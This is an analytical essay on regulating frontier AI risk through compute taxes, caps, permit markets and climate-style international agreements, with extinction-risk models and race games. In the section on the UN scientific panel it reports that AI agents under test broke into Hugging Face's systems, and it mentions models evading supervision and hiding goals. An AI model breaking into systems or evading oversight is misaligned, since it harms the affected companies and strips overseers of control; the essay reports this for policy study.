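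A less familiar part of Weitzman's paper favours limits for AI. The rule above assumes that errors about costs and errors about harm are unrelated. If costs and harm tend to exceed their estimates together, a limit becomes more attractive. Suppose researchers find a method that doubles what a model can learn from each FLOP. Developers then give up more by using less compute, so they will pay a tax that would have stopped them before, even though each FLOP is now more dangerous. A fixed limit would still stop them from buying more compute, although capability would rise.

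The comparison is also limited because Weitzman considered only a single price or a single quantity. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2002) defended taxes against his conclusion, partly by arguing that a tax rate can vary with the amount of pollution. A government could charge little for small training runs and a prohibitive rate for very large ones, which would work much like a limit on size.

### Capping the total or the largest system

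If one sufficiently capable model can cause a catastrophe, the total amount of compute is the wrong thing to limit. Suppose the danger begins with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the annual cap for all runs is 10²⁷. Ten developers could each use a tenth of the cap and stay far below the danger level, or one developer could buy all the permits and train a single model at twice that level. Total compute is the same in both cases, so its marginal damage depends on how developers divide it. A limit of 4 × 10²⁶ on any single run would prevent the second case without restricting the first.

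Trade makes a cap on total compute less safe, because it lets one developer collect enough permits for an enormous run. Saving permits does little harm in Europe's carbon market, but here it would also make enormous runs possible. Firm A could save 400 permits a year for three years and then use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one run, more than the whole annual cap. A permit system for AI would need permits that expired and a limit on run size that developers could not exceed by buying more permits.

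Other proposals to cap compute mostly apply to single systems. *Keep the Future Human* would put a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, and a draft treaty described in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban systems above a certain level.

A limit on run size also becomes weaker as methods improve. At the pace that Patel and Han measured, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would, after about four months, match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To slow this improvement, felipecalerof would also limit the total compute that companies spend on research and development, since they use most of it on experiments that lead to better methods. Below that cap he would charge a tax that rises with use, and he would keep a limit on single runs as a backstop. Slowing the improvement in methods is a better reason to limit total compute than the catastrophe threshold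 is. A cap on the total may also suit harms that build up across many models, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Any lasting limit creates what felipecalerof calls an overhang. Chips and methods keep improving while the limit holds, so each year a developer would gain more by breaking it, and more actors become able to. With tradable permits, the regulator could at least see part of this growing incentive in the permit price. If the price rose from $1 million to $5 million, the regulator would know that the temptation to cheat had grown about as much.

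### A market with a handful of buyers

Trading permits saves money when some firms can cut back at lower cost than others. Weitzman showed that this advantage grows with the number of independent producers and shrinks when their costs rise and fall together. Europe's carbon market covers thousands of installations in different industries, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers. They buy similar chips and react to the same discoveries, so they may have little to gain from trading.

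A small market can still work. In *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, Montero (2009) calculated that auctioning permits to just five polluters on a river in Chile would cut pollution for $3.8 million a year, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard. But those polluters were paper mills and sewage works with very different costs. A permit market on the Fox River in Wisconsin was also supposed to bring large savings, but it produced only one recorded trade.

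Large firms can also manipulate the price. A firm with more permits than it needs can sell fewer to keep the price high, and one with too few can buy fewer to keep it low. Montero found little evidence that this had caused serious trouble, even in the American market for sulphur permits, where four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999. In Europe's carbon market, however, Hintermann (2013) found that firms' permit holdings were consistent with an attempt to manipulate the price and were unlikely to be a precaution against risk.

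AI developers would have a stronger motive to hoard permits, because they compete with each other for customers. A developer could buy 500 permits at $1 million each and leave them unused so that a rival couldn't train its next model. The $500 million would be about four days' revenue for a company earning $45 billion a year, the rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Hoarding would harm competition more than safety, since unused permits mean less training. A regulator could discourage it by limiting how many permits one company may hold. Montero also describes an auction in which each firm pays the cost its purchase imposes on the other bidders, so it gains nothing by misstating how much it values the permits.

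If only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP needed permits, a developer could also avoid the market by training several models just below that threshold and joining them into one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that powerful systems already combine several models with other software. Counting all of a company's compute would close this gap, but the regulator would no longer be targeting high-stakes runs. Enforcement would at least involve few companies, since five large technology firms owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

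The most serious objection is that a market moves compute to whoever will pay most for it. This already happens without permits. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. It does not matter who buys a carbon permit, but the highest bidder for compute may be the developer with the best use for it, or one that has spent less on safety or thinks the danger is imaginary.

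Christoph's multiplier corrects for this only if it is accurate. If firm A sells another 100 permits to firm B, A gives up 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP and B gains about 0.67 × 10²⁶. The trade reduces risk only if B's compute is less than 1.9 times as dangerous per FLOP as A's, which is the ratio of their multipliers. If it is ten times as dangerous, the trade adds more than five times as much risk as it removes.

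Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which shares its main title with Weitzman's paper, studies a regulator with this kind of ignorance. The regulator knows how much buyers want a product and the average harm from each unit, but not whether the keenest buyers do the most harm. She can use any schedule of prices, and she chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case. That policy is a ceiling on how much each buyer may have, like the laws that allow one gun purchase a month. A tax mainly discourages people who do not want the product much, which achieves little if the harm comes from those who do. If the regulator knew that the keenest buyers did less harm than others, a uniform tax could be better.

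An AI regulator knows even less, because nobody has measured the average harm either. But Kang's result is still a reason not to rely on trade. Tradable permits limit total compute but let the most eager buyer take as much of that total as it can afford, while the ceiling in Kang's model applies to each buyer separately.

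## AI's benefits and what they do to the case for a tax

A carbon price discourages emissions, which nobody wants. The owner of a power station would happily sell the same electricity without them. An AI developer cannot separate the danger from the product so easily, because the capability that makes a model dangerous is also what customers pay for. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for its security staff can also find them for an extortionist. A tax on AI capability would therefore fall on what customers want, and opponents can argue that the comparison with carbon fails for this reason.

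The difference is smaller than it looks, because for most of the industrial era nobody could get enough energy without emitting carbon dioxide either, and that energy was very valuable. Tol's *The Private Benefit of Carbon and its Social Cost* puts the average value of the energy people get from fossil fuels at $411 per tonne of carbon dioxide, more than twice the $185 of harm that Rennert and colleagues estimated. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes carbon taxes, publicised the finding in *New Study Finds Carbon’s Private Benefits Exceed Social Costs* and was puzzled that Tol still favoured a carbon tax.

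His position is consistent. He calculated the $411 from energy prices, and in a competitive market the last unit of energy costs about as much to supply as its buyer pays, so it brings almost no net gain to set against the harm. An economist at the Environmental Defense Fund made a related point in reply to a study of coal's "social benefits", arguing that those benefits are private because they go to the people who burn the coal or use the electricity.

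### What buyers already pay for

AI is worth far more to its users than they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each person in a survey between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, American users would have wanted $124.50 on average, but the median user only about $11, so a minority gets most of the value. Across 115 million users, the gain is $172 billion a year, while the main AI companies' revenue from consumers worldwide was about $14 billion in 2025.

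This gain doesn't justify lowering a tax on using AI. In the paint example, without a tax, the paint was worth $1,800 a day more to buyers than they paid for it. The right tax was still $20 a tin, because it deterred only the purchases that buyers valued least. The $1,800 would matter if the government were considering a ban, because a ban would eliminate all of it.

Sellers with market power are an exception. A paint factory with no competitors would make the most profit by selling 30 tins at $70 each. That is already fewer than the 40 that are best for society, and a tax would reduce sales even further. Frontier AI has only a few developers, which could justify a lower tax. But they give away much of their product, so high prices do not seem to be limiting its use.

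### Benefits to outsiders

Benefits to people other than the buyer and seller lower the right tax. Suppose one more unit of compute causes $10 of expected harm to these people.

| External harm | External benefit | Right charge per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Tax of 10 |
| 10 | 4 | Tax of 6 |
| 10 | 14 | Subsidy of 4 |

If a unit causes external harm of 10 and an external benefit of 4, a buyer who would gain 7 from it should have it, because society gains 7 + 4 − 10, or 1. A tax of 10 would stop the purchase, but a tax of 6, the harm minus the benefit, would not. A single net charge like this makes sense only if the harm and the benefit always come together. If the benefit comes from research that a developer publishes and the harm from models that it releases, a government would do better to subsidise the publishing and tax the releases.

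In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), a post in the newsletter Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that compute may have such benefits. He was mainly answering people who want a tax to slow automation or raise money. He objects that a tax on an input raises the cost of everything firms make with it, and cites a comparison with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. That is a good argument against taxing compute to raise revenue, but it does not rule out a tax that corrects a harm, such as a tax on coal, which is also an input.

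Albrecht considers corrective taxes separately and suggests that buying compute may benefit outsiders in two ways. Chipmakers learn from experience, so buying chips today makes later chips cheaper for everyone. Compute may also lead to inventions in other industries that its suppliers don't profit from, as steam power and electricity did. He headed this argument "The optimal rate is below zero", but he concludes only that it is not obvious that governments should tax compute. The learning may stay inside Nvidia, in which case it is not an externality, and he distrusts arguments that use externalities to justify whatever their authors already want.

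Cheaper chips also make dangerous models cheaper to train. Learning therefore adds to the benefits of compute only if one more unit does more good than harm. If it does more harm, making the next unit cheaper adds to that harm. The learning argument is therefore not enough to determine whether compute should be taxed or subsidized.

### How much of an innovation's value its makers capture

Users' gains matter again when a developer decides whether to train a new model. The decision depends on the revenue the model will bring, and the developer has no reason to count what users gain beyond the price or what other firms gain by copying its ideas.

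These gains are usually large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators captured only around 3% of the value of major technological advances. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) found that an extra dollar an American firm spends on research brings society about four times as much as it brings the firm, up from three times in the 1980s.

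A new AI model may do less for outsiders than these averages suggest, because it can take customers from its rivals while giving those customers little they did not already have. The $172 billion is the value of having chatbots at all, rather than of having one more. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the total rose to $183 billion by July 2026, but only because more people were using AI. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

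Even if a model's total benefits were four times its developer's gain, the benefits to others would not offset much risk of extinction. Suppose a new model brings its developer $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, an added extinction risk of one in 2.7 million causes $30 billion of expected harm. Under these assumptions, people should favor a tax on the model if they think it adds more risk than that, and a subsidy if they think it adds less.

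### Growth against the risk of extinction

AI might do much more for outsiders than ordinary research does. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for very fast growth. In his simplest model, a planner acting for everyone chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a constant risk of killing everyone. The planner should keep it running until

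v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v starts at about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10 and the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and v rises. The planner switches the AI off when v reaches 10.

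How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. The table shows Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year.

| Welfare added by each doubling of consumption | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

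If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5, and the planner should never switch the AI on in any row of the table. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the table is more useful for seeing what the planner's choice depends on than for making that choice.

In a second model, society accepts a one-time risk of extinction in return for permanently faster growth. The next table shows the highest risk worth taking, including in an extreme case where AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

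| Welfare added by each doubling | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, welfare has a ceiling that rich people are already close to, so even infinite wealth is worth little risk. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. In the last column, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do, and they can be compared directly with the years that people would lose in a catastrophe.

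Caring more about the future can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. When Jones made his planner discount the future much less, that risk in the lower two rows fell to 3% or less if AI brought only infinite wealth, but rose above 90% if it also doubled lifespans. The rise partly reflects how the model counts people, since a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. The LessWrong user harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried several ways of valuing a larger population and got limits between 8% and 52%.

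The model does not give a tax rate, because it compares total gains with total losses, regardless of who receives them, whereas a tax depends on the difference between a developer's incentives and everyone else's. Even with a limit of 5%, a 4% risk may not be acceptable if six months of testing could halve it. Jones acknowledges that he left out safety research and the option of waiting for it.

### The cost of waiting

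Waiting also has an external cost if AI would have saved people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. In the earlier example, releasing a model six months early caused 800,000 expected deaths. The early release would offset these if it also prevented 2.6% of the deaths in those six months. Some of those deaths could be prevented without a frontier model, since a specialised tool such as AlphaFold can help medical research using far less compute.

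Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. He compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He supposes that success would cure ageing and raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. He counts only people alive now and finds that launching at once would give them a longer life on average than never launching, provided the risk of extinction is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

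The 97% figure depends entirely on averages. By the same arithmetic, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable, a conclusion almost everyone would reject. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, when the practical choice is usually between launching now and later.

Bostrom addresses that choice too, and the answer depends on which deaths count as a cost of waiting. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. The table shows how long to wait for the best chance of surviving both the delay and the launch, assuming a successful launch ends the danger listed in the first column.

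| Danger while waiting | Chance per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% (assumed) | 22 years |
| Death at the world's current rate | 0.8% | 3 to 4 years |
| Death at a constant rate that gives 40 more years of life | 2.5% | None |

The first row follows Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises. The last row assumes, as Bostrom does, that people face the same risk of death every year. This assumption makes waiting look more harmful than it is, because most people alive today are decades from old age. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually zero or a few years, and longer if people discount the future.

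The mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's recommendation is less extreme than this criticism suggests. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Delaying AI can lower welfare even if AI doesn't lengthen lives. Tom Houlden added a six-month pause to Jones's first model in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024). The pause reduced the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, but in most cases it lowered welfare because it delayed the growth from AI. The losses were around 0.4%, while the gains in favourable cases reached 3.3%. An error in his code affected a separate calculation of the best length of pause, and after correction, pausing is worthwhile in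 more cases.

### AI used for defence

AI may also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could counter new biological weapons and help governments avoid war. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could then improve the odds of long-term survival by shortening that period, even if it raised the risk at first.

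Cybersecurity gives a more immediate example. When a model finds a flaw in software that millions of people use, the repair is an external benefit because it protects even those who have never paid for AI. A tax on all compute would make finding such flaws more expensive. But attackers can use the same model, so whether it does more good than harm depends partly on who uses it first and how quickly the software's owners install the repair. Giving defenders early access would preserve much of the benefit and reduce the harm, but a tax that treated defenders and attackers alike would not encourage this.

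### Whether safer AI can replace dangerous AI

A tax is much less costly when buyers can get the same product without the harm. In the paint example, the tax on tins raised society's net gain by $200, but the tax on smoke raised it by $552, because the factory could fit a filter. Solar and wind power similarly let buyers get electricity without burning fossil fuels. A home's lights work equally well on solar power, although the grid needs storage or other plants when the sun is down. Solar panels are hundreds of times cheaper than they were in the 1970s.

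Cheap clean power attracts even companies that do not care about the climate, but Newman doubted that safe AI would ever gain such an advantage over unsafe AI. He therefore thought that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and to some extent nuclear safety, might be a better model for AI than the switch to clean energy. People who work on AI safety call the extra burden of making a system safe an "alignment tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as part of it. At best the tax is zero, so no developer has a reason to release the unsafe version.

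AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued the opposite in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025). Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful, and nearly every leading company adopted it because it improved their products. The post also lists ten recent methods, including a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers and a model that finds errors in other models' work.

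Most of these methods fix faults that customers can see, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. They resemble insulation, which pays for itself through lower heating bills. A test for whether a model is hiding its real goals is more like capturing carbon dioxide from a coal plant's chimney, which costs money and gives the customer nothing extra. Companies will adopt the first kind without much encouragement, but they will need a tax, a subsidy or a rule to adopt the second.

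AE Studio says its ten methods are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may be better at evading supervision. It wants the government to support neglected safety research with grants and computing credits. A commenter asked whether officials could stop companies from collecting these subsidies for ordinary product development. That would be hard because the same method often serves both safety and product development.

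Training models with human feedback also helped make chatbots popular, which helped attract the investment that now pays for larger models. A safety method that makes a model more useful can speed up the development of more dangerous ones, whereas a better solar panel does not make coal more attractive.

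## Climate agreements as models for AI agreements

A tax, limit or liability rule in one country does not bind developers in another. Climate policy has the same weakness, and governments have spent almost 40 years building international institutions to overcome it. Writers on AI have proposed copying several of these institutions. By December 2026 governments had created AI versions of the climate science panel and the yearly climate conference, but no AI versions of the treaties that limit pollution or penalise countries for staying out.

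### A scientific panel

Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists review published research, and governments then approve the summary of each report line by line. This makes it harder for governments to dispute the findings in later negotiations, but a full cycle takes six or seven years. The first report came out in 1990, and countries signed the first climate treaty two years later.

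The company director and AI investor Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, called for an Intergovernmental Panel on AI that would report about every six months. Two bodies already did much of what he wanted, including the one that writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026.

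The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It has 40 members, is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and must report every year. Its first publication, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also said that by the time the evidence is clear enough to guide policy, it may be too late to act. Climate scientists rarely face this difficulty to the same degree.

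The UN's AI panel differs from the IPCC mainly in its distance from governments. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration and membership, but richer countries refused. As a result, no government has to approve the panel's text, which lets it publish quickly but also means that no government has committed itself to the findings. The United States voted against appointing the members. The panel is not fully independent of industry, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

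The panel has already responded quickly to an incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. Bengio said in the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

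The panel responded within months, which the IPCC could not have done, but the panel's briefs get less scientific review than its annual reports. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. A panel like this can establish what happened and where experts agree, but it cannot yet give governments the probabilities they would need to set a price on the risk.

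### Yearly conferences

The countries that signed the 1992 climate treaty, now almost 200, have met nearly every year since 1995. The treaty requires them to report their emissions and gives them a permanent secretariat. They decide by consensus, so a few countries can block almost anything, but they still adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

The nearest AI equivalent is a series of summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next one on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026).

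The AI summits are not held under a treaty, so each host can choose the subject. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risks in Paris, and argues that this was right for the time being because other dangers were more urgent. The host of a climate conference also influences the agenda, but cannot drop emissions from it. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow about twentyfold in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

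The UN also holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027. It is open to all UN members and gives the scientific panel an audience, so it resembles a climate conference more than the summits do. But its members have no treaty to negotiate or carry out. A climate campaigner who attended the first meeting wrote in *Notes from the other existential risk* that the loudest applause was for an appeal about AI's effects on children.

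### Binding limits and free-riding

Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Countries could meet their limits partly by buying credits from each other. China and other developing countries had no limits, the United States never ratified the agreement, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The countries that stayed in met their limits, some with the help of purchased credits, but world emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

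An example with two countries of equal size shows the incentive to stay out of an agreement. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 6 and benefits both countries by 4 each.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A does not cut** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it does not cut, and the same is true of B. So neither cuts and both end up with 0, though each would have had 2 if both had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation not to cut is stronger when there are more countries. If the benefit of 8 from each cut were shared among ten countries, each would gain only 0.8 from its own cut, which would still cost it 6.

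In 2023 two AI safety researchers drafted a treaty that would limit training compute by banning any AI system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have to regulate systems trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP. Countries would declare where their large concentrations of advanced chips were and review the compute limit every year. They would also negotiate the creation of an inspection agency, which could lower the limit as methods improved or lift it if safe development became possible.

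The draft resembles Kyoto only loosely. Kyoto capped each country's total emissions and let countries trade, whereas the draft caps each system and allows no trade. A cap on each system suits a danger that comes from the largest model. The draft is also far stricter than Kyoto. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the ban would have set a limit 95% below the largest well-known model of the time. Because the ban covered possession and use, companies would have had to withdraw models that people already relied on.

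The draft's procedures were weaker than its limits. Kyoto took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The AI treaty would take effect once two countries ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without affecting anyone. Any country could leave with six months' notice, which may be long enough for a country that has prepared in advance to train a frontier model.

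A later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The coalition would limit training, track chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Better methods make any compute limit weaker every year. The research ban addresses this problem, but it would be even harder to verify than the limit. No government has adopted either proposal.

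### The ozone treaty

The most successful environmental treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists ozone depletion among the threats that states with very different world views have tackled together, and Newman recommended learning from the protocol. Neither specifies what an AI version would contain.

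The Montreal Protocol had three features that the Kyoto Protocol lacked. Members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. A fund paid poorer countries' costs of switching to substitutes. Members could also speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without each parliament having to ratify the change. The last feature would be especially useful for AI, because any threshold in an AI agreement would need frequent revision.

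But the treaty succeeded largely because countries wanted to do what it required. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of each agreement's costs and benefits for the United States. The Montreal Protocol would cost $21 billion and bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted. Kyoto would cost $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits. The United States, which had the largest CFC industry, therefore had little reason to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol.

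In theory, AI risk resembles ozone depletion more than climate change in this respect. By the earlier calculation, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $34 trillion to Americans alone, so the United States would gain from any effective measure that cost less, whoever else benefited. But an American halt to AI development would not remove the risk if another country went on to build the same system, whereas American cuts in CFCs protected the ozone layer whatever other countries did. Refrigerator makers could also switch to other chemicals and keep their customers, but AI developers have no safe substitute for capability.

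### Trade clubs

In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to deal with free-riding. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and charge a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, agreements without penalties attracted almost no countries, while a tariff of a few percent was enough to sustain a large club.

The earlier table shows why this can work. If a country outside the club pays a penalty of 3 and A joins, B gets 1 by staying out (4 minus the penalty) and 2 by joining, so B joins too. A club needs a country willing to start it. It also needs a penalty at least as large as the cost of joining, so a club with a high carbon price is harder to maintain. Since January 2026, the European Union has charged importers for the carbon in steel, cement and some other goods, but the charge is based on each product's carbon content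 and does not penalise countries for their policies.

The closest proposal for AI restricts access to chips instead of imposing tariffs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have an identity number and an entry in a registry, and auditors would check at random that it was where its owner claimed.

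A chip ban has an advantage over a tariff because it works even when it fails to persuade the country it targets. A country that pays a tariff can keep polluting, but one without advanced chips will find it hard to train a frontier model. Chips also have few suppliers. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps in the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 makers of each item that nuclear exporters control.

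American export controls already restrict chip sales to China, but they are not a club, because China cannot escape them by regulating its developers. They may also be weakening the threat of withholding chips, which a club would rely on. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy as it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips is still a valuable reward. That access will be worth little to China once it can make good enough chips itself, so a club would be easier to start now than later.

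### Racing to be first

A climate club discourages countries from free-riding on other countries' emissions cuts. With AI, the temptation may be to get there first, which is a different strategic problem. Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligent AI or hold back. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, because winning brings a lasting economic and military advantage. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. But racing may also lead to a loss of control, in which case each country loses 400 and there is no prize. The risk of this is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, since competitors cut corners. All these numbers are invented. The average results are as follows:

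| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −130, B gets 50 |
| **A races** | A gets 50, B gets −130 | A gets −80, B gets −80 |

The AI race is also a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. A country that holds back alone helps its rival win, whereas one that cuts emissions alone pays for a benefit it shares with the rest of the world.

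*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, treats AGI and climate change as two games and ranks the possible outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). It argues that the games also develop differently over time.

| | Both cooperate | Only the other country cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this country cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, short term | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
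| Climate, long term | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AGI, short and long term | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

According to the essay, climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but damage builds up until each country gains more from a stable climate than from free riding. Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish those that cheat. Neither applies to AGI in this account, because AGI does not lose value as countries compete for it, the first to reach it may win for good, and countries cannot see how far ahead or how careless their rivals are. Even over time, cooperation remains best for humanity but only second best for each country.

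The essay is too optimistic about climate. Visible damage has done little to produce cooperation so far. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which led to action in proportion to the problem. Cheaper technology has probably done more. If the cost of cutting in the first table falls from 6 to 3, a country that cuts gets a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3, so it comes out ahead even if no other country cuts.

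The essay also contains the best argument against its own conclusion, which is that the winner benefits only if it can control what it has built, and racing makes control less likely. As a hypothetical example, the risk of losing control might be 30% if one country races and 40% if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −190, B gets −50 |
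| **A races** | A gets −50, B gets −190 | A gets −160, B gets −160 |

Now neither country wants to race alone, which is true with these payoffs whenever the risk from a single racer is above 20%. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, but race if it expects B to race, because it would then get −160 by racing and −190 by holding back. In this example, holding back is the better choice if A thinks B is more than 37.5% likely to do the same. Inspections could raise A's confidence above that level without changing any of the payoffs.

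Both countries also have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risks at 30% and 40% but B still puts them at 10% and 20%, B will race whatever A does, and A will then race too. One optimistic government can therefore prevent an agreement, much as one optimistic developer can expose everyone else to its mistake. Shared evidence is more valuable for AI than it was for climate change, where a government that doubts the science mostly just fails to help. Clear demonstrations of models escaping their operators' control might persuade both sides. The Hugging Face incident was one such demonstration, but *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that public attention soon moved on, as it does after floods.

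### Fewer countries, harder promises

An AI agreement would have some practical advantages over a climate agreement. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but Belfield thinks AI regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, most of them in the United States and China. These two countries have about a fifth of the world's people and would suffer about a fifth of the deaths in an extinction, while the company insiders in the earlier example suffered only one death in 800,000. The two governments therefore have a much stronger selfish reason for caution than the companies they regulate.

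Two advantages on Newman's list are less useful than they look. Safety measures cost little directly, but a country that holds back in the racing game also gives up the prize, which is its main loss. Politicians can more easily take the risk seriously when developers admit the danger, but a developer who believes in the danger may still race if it expects rivals to continue, as the tables show.

The greatest disadvantage of an AI agreement is that cheating would be hard to detect and could matter a great deal. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the extra pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The ozone layer survived several years of this cheating. A secret training run would be harder to detect because it leaves no trace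 in the air, and a single one could decide the AI race.

Inspectors could still check the chips they know about. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip that its owner has declared idle. If the chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with a hidden training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. If a developer were secretly using 10% of its supposedly idle chips, 44 random puzzles would have a 99% chance of reaching at least one of them. The method cannot check undeclared chips, so proposals of this kind usually begin with a registry.

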